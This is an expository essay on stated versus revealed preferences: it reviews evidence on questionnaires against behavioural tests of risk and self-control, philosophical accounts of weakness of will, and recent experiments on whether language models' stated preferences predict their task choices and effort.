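When she opens the app each morning, she is choosing the second of these over the third. If thousands of students do the same and all share her ranking, each of them would pay £10 to be rid of the platform. Their daily use cannot show this, because none of them can choose a university without the platform. An observer who sees only that use may conclude that the platform makes each of them £40 better off.

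The student understands her options and has the willpower to pick the best one, so her choice would pass the tests for defaults, complexity and inexperience. To learn that she would rather the platform disappeared, researchers need her to compare two situations that she can't bring about alone. They could hold a vote, or collect bids and remove the platform if the students offer enough. Either would give the students a reason to take the decision seriously. But somebody must first think of the option and ask the students about it, and nobody will ever hold a vote on most such options.

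## Questionnaires against behavioural tests

Researchers can rarely hold a vote or wait years to see which job somebody takes, so they often set up small choices in a laboratory or on a computer. When they have given both these tests and questionnaires to the same people, the questionnaires have usually predicted everyday behaviour better, although anyone who accepts step 5 should expect the opposite. However, participants usually reported their everyday behaviour themselves, which gives questionnaires an advantage.

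### A lottery, a stop signal and a question

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, used a typical lottery task. Interviewers visited 450 adults in Germany and showed each a table with 20 rows. In every row, the person chose between a sure sum and a lottery that paid €300 or nothing with equal probability. The sure sum rose by €10 a row, from €0 to €190. A random draw then picked one row, and each participant had a one-in-seven chance of receiving what they had chosen in it.

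The row where someone switches to the sure sum measures their willingness to take risks. The lottery pays €150 on average, so a person who switches at €80 will give up €70 of expected winnings to avoid the gamble. About 78% of participants preferred some sure sum below €150.

Tests of self-control often measure reaction times. In the stop-signal task, a participant presses a key as fast as she can to identify shapes on a screen. On some trials a tone sounds just after the shape appears, and she has to hold back. Suppose she normally takes 500 milliseconds to press, and stops half the time when the tone comes 300 milliseconds after the shape. Stopping then takes her about 200 milliseconds. Psychologists treat a short stopping time as a sign of good response inhibition, the ability to cancel an action already under way.

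Dohmen and colleagues used a questionnaire that asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they generally were to take risks. Economists have reasons to distrust the answers, since ticking 8 has no consequences for the respondent and two people who tick it may have different risks in mind.

### What one question predicted

The 450 people answered this question before they played the lottery. More than 20 minutes and 85 other questions separated the two, to make people less likely to choose a row just to match their answer. Those who said they were more willing to take risks wanted a larger sure sum before they would give up the lottery. The relationship was statistically significant at the 1% level, but with 450 people a correlation of about .12 is enough for that, so it could have been weak.

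Dohmen and colleagues also had answers from 22,019 people in a national survey. Answers to the general question predicted who owned stocks, played sport, worked for themselves and smoked. Questions about a particular kind of risk predicted behaviour in their own area better, as the compatibility principle would suggest. If someone's willingness to take career risks was one standard deviation higher, their chance of being self-employed was 43% higher relative to the average. The figure was 34% for financial risks and owning stocks, and 20% for health risks and smoking.

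The survey also asked people how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. Their answers predicted who owned stocks, but not who smoked or was self-employed. Because the investment was hypothetical, this didn't compare a questionnaire with a behavioural test. Dohmen and colleagues used the paid lottery to check the survey question, and didn't test whether the lottery predicted smoking or self-employment.

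### Thirty-nine measures of risk

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, made a more direct comparison. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, over a day. Some were self-descriptions, like the question about willingness to take risks. Others asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were behavioural tasks, most of them paid, including lotteries and a game in which people pump up a balloon that may burst.

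Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated everything. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. A value of 1 means everyone keeps their position relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first score does not help predict the second.

| Kind of measure | Test-retest reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind | Average correlation with self-descriptions |
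|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | .68 | .20 | .20 |
| Reported risky activities | .65 | .18 | .13 |
| Behavioural tasks | .46 | .08 | .06 |

The tasks agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with the self-descriptions. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average position across the tasks, the result looked almost the same as if they had assigned the ranks at random. A person who seemed bold with the balloon could easily seem cautious with the lotteries, so a researcher could not safely treat the score from one task as that person's "true" willingness to take risks.

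By contrast, Frey and colleagues could extract a general factor from the self-descriptions and reported activities, which is a single score for what the measures had in common. Its test-retest reliability was .85, but it explained little or nothing about how people behaved in the tasks.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap in a much larger review, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated reliability at .61 for self-descriptions, .60 for reported activities and .25 for behavioural tasks. Their model separated random error from real change over time, so the low figure for tasks isn't just due to people becoming more or less cautious. Correlations between different kinds of measure were around .1 or lower.

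### Self-control and everyday life

Research on self-control has produced similar results. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires to 522 people online, and 150 of them repeated the full set within four months. Average test-retest reliability was .80 for the questionnaires and .45 for the tasks, though some tasks were much more reliable, including those asking people to choose between money now and more money later.

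The researchers then tried to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. They built each prediction from some of the participants and tested it on others, because a formula tested on the people used to build it will look too accurate. On average, the questionnaires explained 10% of the variation in an outcome (a correlation of about .32) and the tasks explained 1% (about .10). At best, the questionnaires explained 29% and the tasks 6%. Adding the tasks to the questionnaires noticeably improved the prediction only for income and related milestones.

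The questionnaires were moderately useful for predicting these outcomes, but the tasks were nearly useless for most of them. This is a problem for step 5, because many of the tasks were meant to measure the self-control that people supposedly need to drink less or save more.

### A robust effect with unreliable scores

Some of these tasks produce effects that are among the most dependable in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than when "blue" does. *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) points out that even small studies find this effect, although individual scores often change a good deal when people take the test again. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) called this combination "the reliability paradox".

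This stops looking paradoxical once we separate the average effect from the differences between people. In each of two invented groups, the conflicting word slows people down by 30 milliseconds on average. Measurement error is the same in both groups, but the size of the slowdown varies much less from person to person in one of them.

| | Similar group: true delay | Week 1 | Week 2 | Varied group: true delay | Week 1 | Week 2 |
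|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Person 2 | 29 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 26 | 36 | 30 | 26 | 36 |
| Person 4 | 31 | 25 | 27 | 42 | 36 | 38 |
| Person 5 | 32 | 38 | 33 | 54 | 60 | 55 |

In the similar group, all ten measurements lie between 25 and 38, so the effect is clear. But the ranking is mostly noise. Person 3 has the second-smallest delay in week 1 and the largest in week 2, and the correlation between the weeks is .11. In the varied group, the same errors don't change the ranking, and the correlation is .95.

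Experimenters therefore want people to differ little on a task, whereas personality testers want them to differ a lot. According to *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, tasks may have become popular because they produce a strong average effect, which they do best when people vary little. A task chosen this way is good for measuring how conflicting words affect people in general, but bad for finding out who is most easily distracted.

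### Better measurement is only part of the answer

Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. The highest correlation we should expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With Frey and colleagues' averages, self-descriptions and tasks should have correlated at √(.68 × .46), or about .56, if they measured exactly the same thing. They correlated at .06, and low reliability can't account for a gap that large. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well different measures of risk agreed.

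Researchers can make tasks more reliable. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned tasks gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials each. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found that adding trials also helped, and that measuring some traits may take more than one session. But Eisenberg and colleagues had already removed much of the noise by combining many task scores into five broader ones, and these highly reliable scores still explained only 1% of the variation in outcomes.

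A task can also reliably measure the wrong thing. Eisenberg and colleagues found that stopping times in the stop-signal task correlated with estimates of how long people take to see something and move a finger, so someone with a short stopping time may just see and move quickly.

Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht offered a broader explanation in 2020. They agreed that experimenters had designed tasks to reduce differences between people. They also argued, according to the summary in *Same same, but different*, that the two methods require different mental processes, since people perform during a task but reflect on how they perform when answering a questionnaire. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* mentions the related explanation that tasks measure the best people can do, while questionnaires measure what they typically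 do.

The man who orders takeaways could be excellent at the stop-signal task, because he has been told to stop when he hears a tone, is trying to, and only has to keep trying for a fraction of a second. At home at nine in the evening, he has no signal to stop and may not be trying to. If he says on a questionnaire that he often gives in to temptation, he is describing evenings like this.

More recent work supports this account but does not settle it. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) found that scores on the stop-signal task were largely unrelated to questionnaire answers. It suggests that a single session captures a person's momentary state, whereas even a questionnaire about the past four weeks averages over many situations. It also mentions the lack of variation between people, and its results fit both explanations.

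Frey and colleagues raise another possibility, that the payments in their tasks were too small for people to take the risks seriously. Larger payments might help, but self-descriptions were more consistent than behaviour in the tasks, even though people weren't paid for them.

### When people report the outcome too

A defender of behavioural tests can object that the questionnaires had an unfair advantage. Eisenberg and colleagues asked participants about their drinking, health and money. Dohmen and colleagues' survey also relied on self-reports of stock ownership and smoking, and Frey and colleagues counted self-reported risky activities. As with self-reported exercise, someone who wants to look good can slant both their questionnaire answers and their reports of the outcome in the same direction.

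This shared method could matter a great deal. Suppose impulsiveness and drinking were unrelated, but 30% of the variation in people's answers about each came from the same wish to look restrained. The answers would then correlate at .30, close to the .32 that Eisenberg and colleagues' average implies. Nobody has shown that the bias is that large, but their data can't rule it out.

Eisenberg and colleagues raise the problem themselves, along with a less sinister version in which someone thinks, "I drink heavily, therefore I am impulsive." His answers about drinking and impulsivity would both be honest, but the impulsivity questionnaire would only be an indirect way of asking how much he drinks.

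Shared method can inflate the questionnaires' 10%, but it doesn't explain why the figure for the tasks was only 1%. The reports of drinking, smoking and income could explain that figure only if they were too inaccurate for even a good test to predict. Shared method also doesn't explain the tasks' low reliability or why their results don't agree with one another. The evidence against brief tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for questionnaires.

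Some of the evidence for self-report doesn't depend on self-reported outcomes. In Dohmen and colleagues' experiment, the survey question predicted lottery choices that interviewers recorded. Rogers and Aida found that stated intentions also helped to predict turnout in official voting records, although they didn't compare these intentions with a behavioural test.

Reports from other people provide a partial check on self-reports. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which acquaintances' descriptions of people correlated at about .5 with those people's descriptions of themselves, but at only about .1 with behavioural tasks. The acquaintances may have believed what the person told them, but they had presumably also seen how the person behaved.

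In the study of socio-emotional skills in low-income French schools, questionnaires again did better than a behavioural task. The teachers' questionnaire about their students had the highest correlation with behavioural and school outcomes, although researchers had expected it to be the worst method. This supports questionnaires more than it supports self-knowledge, because the teachers were describing somebody else. If the teachers also gave the marks, their opinion of a student could have affected both the marks and their questionnaire answers.

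Few studies have used records to compare questionnaires directly with behavioural tests. Mata, Frey and colleagues complained in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that research on risk preference lacked studies of later outcomes. Bagaïni and colleagues still wanted more such studies in 2025, and suggested using hospital visits, share portfolios and arrest records. Until researchers do this work, we won't know how much of the questionnaires' lead over the tasks would remain if outcomes were taken from records.

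### Five minutes or five years

These results don't discredit a long record of real choices. A lottery task samples a few minutes of behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, often for small stakes, whereas a bank statement covers years of decisions that mattered to the person making them, so chance variations tend to cancel out. Past voting, which is behaviour, predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts did. Some self-reports of activities were also very stable. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of questions about smoking at .91.

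Records of past behaviour are harder to compare than results from a laboratory task, where everyone faces the same options. Someone who has never owned a car can't have a history of dangerous driving, and someone with no savings won't own shares however much he likes risk. To compare two people's records, a researcher has to know what options each person had.

Self-descriptions may also work because they draw on such a record. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questions about risk by remembering what they have done in typical situations. If so, a woman who rates her risk-taking 8 out of 10 is summarising years of observations, far more than a laboratory could collect in an afternoon. She wouldn't need to know why she took those risks, so her accuracy is compatible with step 2. Somebody who had watched her for as long might give her the same score.

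That limits what we can learn about wants from the success of questionnaires. The man who orders takeaway may accurately describe himself as giving in to temptation because he remembers the last hundred evenings, but we can't tell from either his self-control score or his orders whether he would rather have cooked.

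## Which preference counts as the real one

Suppose the man who orders takeaways knows what they cost, has a working cooker and gets home at six. He says he would rather cook, and then he orders a curry. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own judgement about what is best. He hasn't got any facts wrong, so giving him more information won't tell us whether he really wants to cook. Most accounts treat either his words or his behaviour as the real preference and then have to explain the other.

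### The repentant drinker

The economist Bryan Caplan sides with behaviour. In a 2007 post on Econlib, he argues that much and perhaps most talk about self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, and that there is often no inner conflict behind it. His example is a man who loses his wife and children because of his drinking. If the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family, admitting it will horrify people, but if he says he has been a fool, some of them will pity him. He can keep drinking either way, so he has a good reason to say he wants to stop.

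Caplan thinks "I can't" often works in the same way. In *Self Help Is Like a Vaccine*, he argues that people say it because "I don't feel like it" sounds worse. He has also suggested that if someone would stop doing something at gunpoint, they are able to stop, and they carry on because they prefer to. But a commenter on the blog LessWrong pointed out that a person with a broken foot could probably climb the stairs at gunpoint too. Caplan's gunpoint test shows that someone can stop when the alternative is bad enough, but not what they would choose if stopping were easier.

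Another commenter in that discussion has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and describes touching a red dish on the way out of the house because of a nagging fear that their mother will die otherwise. They know the dish makes no difference, and they find both the urge and the touching unpleasant. They prefer touching the dish in the economist's sense, but it would be strange to conclude that they don't want to be rid of the habit.

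### Two theories of the same drinker

That discussion followed Scott Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), written under the name Yvain. In it, Alexander calls Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory and contrasts it with the Naive Theory, which holds that the drinker really wants to stop but an unconscious force takes over his actions. Alexander was still arguing with Caplan about psychiatry in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020).

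Alexander once found the Cynic's Theory plausible, but it didn't fit his own procrastination. He believes that he would rather study, and never catches himself thinking that he loves browsing Reddit and will trick everyone into believing otherwise. The cynic can reply that people persuade others best when they have first persuaded themselves, so the conscious mind believes what it tells others. But then, Alexander says, the two theories describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. They disagree only about which preference to call "real". Alexander sides with the conscious mind, because it can reason and care about morality.

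He thinks this choice has political consequences. A wealthy woman might belong to several environmental organisations and want higher taxes to pay for conservation, but refuse to give up her SUV. Her wants may not conflict, though a cynic will say that she doesn't really care about the environment. Giving up one car would be a big sacrifice for her and achieve almost nothing, whereas a tax would pay for conservation on a scale she couldn't manage alone. She is in much the same position as the student who uses a social media platform every day and would pay to have it removed for everyone.

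Alexander's two theories are equivalent only because he has changed Caplan's. Caplan's drinker knows what he prefers and isn't torn. If he were privately offered a free pill that removed his taste for alcohol, he wouldn't take it. A drinker who sincerely wanted to stop might well take it, at least on a sober morning. With Caplan's theory unchanged, the two theories predict different behaviour when nobody is watching, or when people can easily change their future behaviour.

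### Effort without an audience

Alexander says he has tried techniques to stop procrastinating without telling anyone, and that some worked. A student who only wanted to look hard-working would have no reason to block Reddit in secret. Alexander concedes that he could be lying about this too, and that his example should persuade only readers who have done the same or caught someone else doing it.

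Secret effort is good evidence against lying but weaker evidence against the press secretary view, because someone who sincerely believes he wants to study might act on that belief when he is alone. But secret effort does make the view harder to state. If the conscious mind determined only what people say, as Alexander summarises the view, they would complain about their bad habits and never do anything about them. When someone blocks a website because he believes he wants to study, his conscious belief affects his actions as well as his speech, just as if-then plans do.

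Paying to restrict yourself is easier for other people to observe. In 2007, academics at Yale were about to launch stickK.com, a company that lets people sign contracts with themselves. A customer who fails to lose the agreed weight forfeits money to a charity, friends or family. Caplan predicted that the market would stay small, arguing that most obese people and alcoholics don't want to change, at least if changing means being hungry or sober.

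Caplan returned to the subject in a 2014 Econlib post, when stickK claimed to have $17 million at stake and to have prevented the smoking of 2.5 million cigarettes. About 340 people who smoke 20 a day would smoke that many in a year. Caplan considers the excuse that shops can't help people smoke less because a smoker charged extra at his local shop would buy his cigarettes elsewhere. He replies that smokers could promise to forfeit $100 for every pack they smoke, wherever they buy it, and take a weekly cheek swab to test for nicotine. He questions how much anyone who refuses the swab cares about smoking less.

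People may care a good deal about a goal and still have sound reasons to refuse a contract that penalises them for failing. One reader pointed out that such a contract is worth signing only if it improves the chance of success by enough to justify the money at risk. Suppose a man orders takeaways five nights a week, and at noon each day he would pay £3 to cook that evening instead. He could sign a contract that costs him £10 per takeaway, but if he expected to give in twice a week anyway, he would gain three evenings of cooking, worth £9, and lose £20. He should sign only if he expects to give in about once a week or less. A much larger penalty, such as £100, might stop him giving in at all, but he could then lose that much if a late train left him no time to cook.

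People may also underestimate their temptations, and so see no need for a contract. In *Learning Self-Control*, the economist Nageeb Ali models someone who uses experience to predict how tempted he will be and decides how far to restrict himself. Even if he learns rationally, he may never discover the full extent of his temptation. This explanation works less well for the temptation to spend instead of save, where Ali finds grounds for assuming that people do come to understand their own weakness.

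Alexander makes a different objection, that there is no reason to expect the unconscious mind to influence the decision to use stickK less than any other decision. That seems too strong, because someone can sign up at noon, when the curry doesn't tempt him. Demand for stickK is still a poor measure of how many people want to restrict themselves, since there are many other ways to do it. Some people just don't keep biscuits in the house, and nobody counts them. One of Caplan's readers cites Weight Watchers, a large company whose members weigh in at meetings. Another agreed to pay $20, usually to his mother, whenever he missed one of his three weekly workouts, and says he missed only two or three in four or five months.

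### The bowl of cashews

The economist Richard Thaler tells a story about guests at a dinner party who ate half a bowl of cashews in five minutes. He hid the bowl in the kitchen so that they wouldn't spoil their appetites, and everyone was happy. As Špecián points out, a strict believer in revealed preference can't explain this, because on that view removing the option people keep choosing can't make them better off.

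The guests' happiness is a kind of self-report, and they may have been polite to their host. Suppose instead that one of them had carried the bowl out herself when nobody else was in the room. If she simply preferred eating cashews, she would have left the bowl on the table, and she could also have left it there if she preferred not to eat them and found that easy. Removing it makes sense if she expected either to eat them or to find resisting unpleasant, and wanted to avoid both.

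So an act like this can reveal a preference that matches what she said she wanted. It contradicts the extreme version of step 4, because "I'd like to stop eating these" would have helped an observer predict what she did next. But it doesn't prove that she really wanted to stop. She chose the cashews while they were in reach and then chose to put them out of reach, so her choices conflict with each other as well as with her words. We also can't always trust the choice that restricts the other one. A woman who works every weekend might leave her laptop with a friend so that she has to rest, while another might leave her television with a friend so that she has to work. Both are restricting themselves, and we would still have to decide whether either is better off.

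### Wanting to want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals because they have wants about their own wants. An addict may want heroin and also want not to want it. Frankfurt called the craving a first-order desire and the wish to be free of it a second-order desire. He was most interested in which desire a person wants to act on. A doctor might want to feel a craving for heroin to understand her patients, but she wouldn't want the craving to make her take any.

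Frankfurt described two addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants to act on a different desire, so when he takes the drug, he is in a sense acting against his own will. The willing addict is content to act on his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. On this account, the man really wants to cook if he wants to act on his desire to cook.

A second-order desire is still a desire, so if we can doubt whether the man identifies with his craving for curry, we can also doubt whether he identifies with his wish to be free of it. Perhaps he picked that wish up from his mother and would be happier without it. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Second-order desires are also easy to fake. "I wish I didn't want to drink" is very close to what Caplan's drinker would say to avoid horrified looks, so we would still want to know whether he takes the pill.

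Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein look for the real preference by removing mistakes. They want governments to help people get what those people would choose for themselves, which an early paper of theirs described as what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this means imagining a perfectly rational agent inside every person, whose preferences we could identify if human psychology didn't interfere. They see no reason to believe such an agent exists.

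In a master's thesis on the dispute, Lever discusses the example of Jane, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. She knows what both taste like and what they do to her health. Even if she reasoned faultlessly, she would still have to weigh pleasure tonight against her health in ten years, and she couldn't work out how by logic. She may have no hidden preference that the position of the cake has distorted.

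Saying that Jane would choose fruit if she had perfect self-control doesn't settle which preference is real, because it assumes that eating cake is a failure of control, which is what we were trying to establish. Špecián raises a related worry about officials who give priority to people's long-term preferences. People often claim to want an industrious, healthy and moral life partly because it sounds good, so a government that steers them towards it may be forcing them to live up to an image they present to others.

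### The gut, the head and the good

Most people feel that the sober side of an addict is the real one. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that this feeling has little to do with which desire the addict rejects. He first describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. He then reverses the case, so that Sandra is disgusted by heroin but wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it. If second-order desires like this wish were decisive, we should say that her disgust isn't part of her true self. Knobe thinks people tend to say that it is, because they assume that a person's true self is drawn to what is good.

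Knobe's third case involves no moral question. Sandra is drawn to one university subject, but whenever she reflects on the choice, she concludes that she ought to study another. Knobe says that in this case most people identify her true self with the unreflective urge.

*The Head, Heart, and Soul* tested similar ideas in four experiments with 3,399 American adults. In one preregistered experiment, about 1,200 people read about someone whose gut feeling favoured an action and whose careful thinking opposed it, or the reverse. Some actions were ordinary, such as buying a sandwich, and others were wrong, such as stealing one. According to the paper's supplement, participants were slightly more inclined to think the person truly wanted to act when the gut feeling favoured it, by about a quarter of a point on the rating scale. Whether the action was wrong made about five times as much difference.

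People were especially unwilling to attribute bad desires to themselves. They rated their own and others' desire to do ordinary things almost equally (4.03 and 3.94), but rated their own desire to do wrong things at 2.31 and others' at 2.95. We would expect this from a press secretary, but people may also have been right that they are less inclined than others to do wrong things, such as stealing sandwiches.

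In a further study, 409 people read about characters who were torn over abortion, global warming, monogamy and patriotism, and said how each character should work out their true preference.

| The character's gut favoured | Participants | "Listen to your gut" | "Think for a long time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liberal option | Liberals | 56% | 35% |
| The liberal option | Conservatives | 32% | 59% |
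| The conservative option | Liberals | 35% | 56% |
| The conservative option | Conservatives | 62% | 31% |

Both groups trusted whichever process led to the answer they agreed with. They don't seem to have noticed, since they presented their answers as judgements about gut feeling and reasoning, and fewer than 6% said that the character should follow what other people do or approve of. The bias was weaker in another study, where Democrats and Republicans differed by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers also found that they could remove the bias by describing a person as bad deep down. When they described the person as good deep down, participants tended to attribute their own view on abortion to that person.

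Other research suggests that how much people trust intuition depends on the decision and the person. *Deciding to be Authentic* reports two preregistered experiments in which people recommended intuition for some decisions because they associated it with authenticity. *True to which self?*, which covers 11 studies and 3,264 people, found that the more people relied on reason rather than feelings, the more satisfied they were after resisting temptation. So we can't tell which preference is the man's real one by asking how he feels after an evening of cooking, because his answer will partly reflect whether he trusts reason or feelings.

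These studies measure opinions about what people really want, so they can't establish what anyone really wants. They do give us a reason to distrust our own opinions about it. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, link beliefs about the true self to judgements about whether someone has shown weakness of will at all. An onlooker who says that the drinker "really" wants to stop may mostly mean that he ought to.

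### Saying it as a commitment

This section has so far treated "I want to cook more" as a report that is accurate or inaccurate depending on some fact about the speaker. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that this misses much of what people do when they say what they want. A woman asked whether she wants to leave her job usually thinks about the job rather than looking inward for a desire, and she answers by making up her mind. If she instead accepted her therapist's opinion that she wants to leave, much as she would accept a blood test result, she would be describing herself as an observer might, without having taken a position on whether to go.

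Victoria McGeer adds that people can make such statements true afterwards. If the man tells his girlfriend that he wants to cook more, she may buy him a wok and ask on Thursday what he is making. He has given her grounds to complain if he orders in again, and he may cook partly to avoid the complaint. His statement then predicts his behaviour because saying it gave him a reason to cook, even if he had no settled preference beforehand. Cushman's useful fictions could similarly guide later choices.

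Doris (2016), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, reaches a related conclusion while accepting most of the psychology behind step 2. He agrees that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour, but denies that they need accurate self-awareness to be responsible for it. In his view, people manage to live by their values by talking with one another, even though they know very little about themselves.

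Suppose a press secretary tells reporters that the government will publish a report by Friday, when nobody has decided to do so. Officials now have to publish it or explain why they haven't, so her statement has affected policy. If people's statements about themselves work the same way, the mental systems that produce speech have some influence over the systems that make decisions, even if the speech systems had no inside information to begin with.

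How much such statements influence behaviour is an empirical question. If "I want to cook" only reports a want, the man's dinners should be the same whether he says it to his girlfriend or writes it on an anonymous form. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one or the other and recording what they eat. The result might not favour the commitment view, because Gollwitzer and colleagues found in 2009 that people are less likely to carry out some flattering intentions once others have noticed them.

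The commitment view also explains some desires better than others. The man can decide that he wants to cook more, but deciding won't make him hungry for lentils. And a commitment can hold people to something that doesn't suit them. A student who tells his father that he wants to be a lawyer may practise law for thirty years, and his career would match his words even if the work never suited him.

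## Stated and acted preferences in language models

Researchers can come close to replaying the same choice with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a way that is impossible with people. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail, and start each time from a blank conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. When they say that a model prefers an option, they usually mean only that it picks that option more often, whether or not it feels anything.

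### Is picking an option a choice?

A researcher might ask a model to choose between receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used pairs of outcomes like these and found that more capable models gave more consistent rankings. The model's choice has no effect on which outcome happens. In people, an answer to such a question is a stated preference, even though the question takes the form of a choice, and hypothetical bias appears in answers of this kind. A model's consistent choices can still look like revealed preferences, because economists look for the same consistency in shoppers' receipts, but shoppers pay for what they choose.

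Studies of models disagree about which preferences count as stated and which as revealed. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats picks like these as stated preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) uses "revealed" for a model's answer about a specific imaginary case, such as whether a driverless car should swerve, and *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) does the same with moral dilemmas. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that an imaginary case isn't a choice the model actually faces, and calls a preference revealed only if the model has to perform the task it picks.

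| Study | Stated preference | Revealed preference | What follows from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A general principle | An answer about a particular case | Nothing |
| Mahajan and colleagues | A pick between two abstract values | A pick between two actions in a dilemma | Nothing |
| Yamin and colleagues | How bad the model says each kind of mistake is | Its decisions about described patients | Nothing |
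| Wang and colleagues | A pick between described outcomes | A pick between two tasks | The model has to start the task |

Only Wang and colleagues measured revealed preferences by the standard used for people. The other three studies compared general answers with specific ones, which is still useful, but a mismatch between those answers doesn't show that a model acts differently from what it says.

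Wang and colleagues offered 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models generally picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This differs from a human choice, because a person who picks the shorter task saves time. A model's pick does determine what it writes next, but nobody knows whether writing more is a burden to it.

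### Offering a model what it prefers

If a person wants something, offering it as a reward should sometimes make them work harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or enacting a particular policy, and ranked the outcomes from its choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

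The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

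| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent for each task) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

A figure of 50% would mean no difference. For preferred outcomes, the uncertainty range was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit was probably small. Telling the models to try harder clearly improved the judges' ratings, though some of the improvement may be due to length. Outside translation, the instruction made the texts 14 to 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts.

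One objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes, presented in the same way, made the work worse, which shows that the promised outcome could affect the writing. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so a description of one might worsen the writing whether or not the model treats the competition as real.

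Another possibility is that the models were already writing as well as they could. That seems unlikely, because essays written under an instruction to try harder easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, while essays written for a preferred outcome were no better than the ordinary ones (judges chose them 48.6% of the time). Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

The result's implications for wanting are less clear. Someone who would rather save 1,000 people than 60 might write the best essay she could for either. The models also wrote no better for preferred outcomes than for prompts that promised nothing, which makes this explanation less convincing. But Zhou and Ackerman didn't run the experiment on people, so we don't know how much a preferred outcome would improve a person's essay. They also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

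### Liking a task and working for a reward

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it. They tended to choose the one they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, its rating for that task was 12 points higher on average.

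The paper's results section describes the models as carrying out the task they selected, but according to its methods section, the researchers stopped the output just after the selection. The researchers had still told the models to do the task, so this is closer to a real choice than a hypothetical one between a kayak and less poverty.

A model's rating of a task beforehand also correlated with the judged quality of its answer, at about .33 on average. But the tasks differed in difficulty as well as appeal. One was to count from one to a billion, which no model could finish in a single answer. A low rating there could be a forecast that the answer will be poor rather than a sign that the model doesn't want to do the task. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

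In other experiments, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same, and their results were much closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising $1,000 for success raised the models' reported motivation, but positive incentives improved the work only for some models and some wordings. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference and there was "no point in trying hard" reliably made the work worse, but that is almost an instruction not to try. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman's most effective prompt was an instruction to try.

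So these models' statements helped predict which task they would select, but the rewards they rated highly did little to improve their work. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar result from an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effect on their performance.

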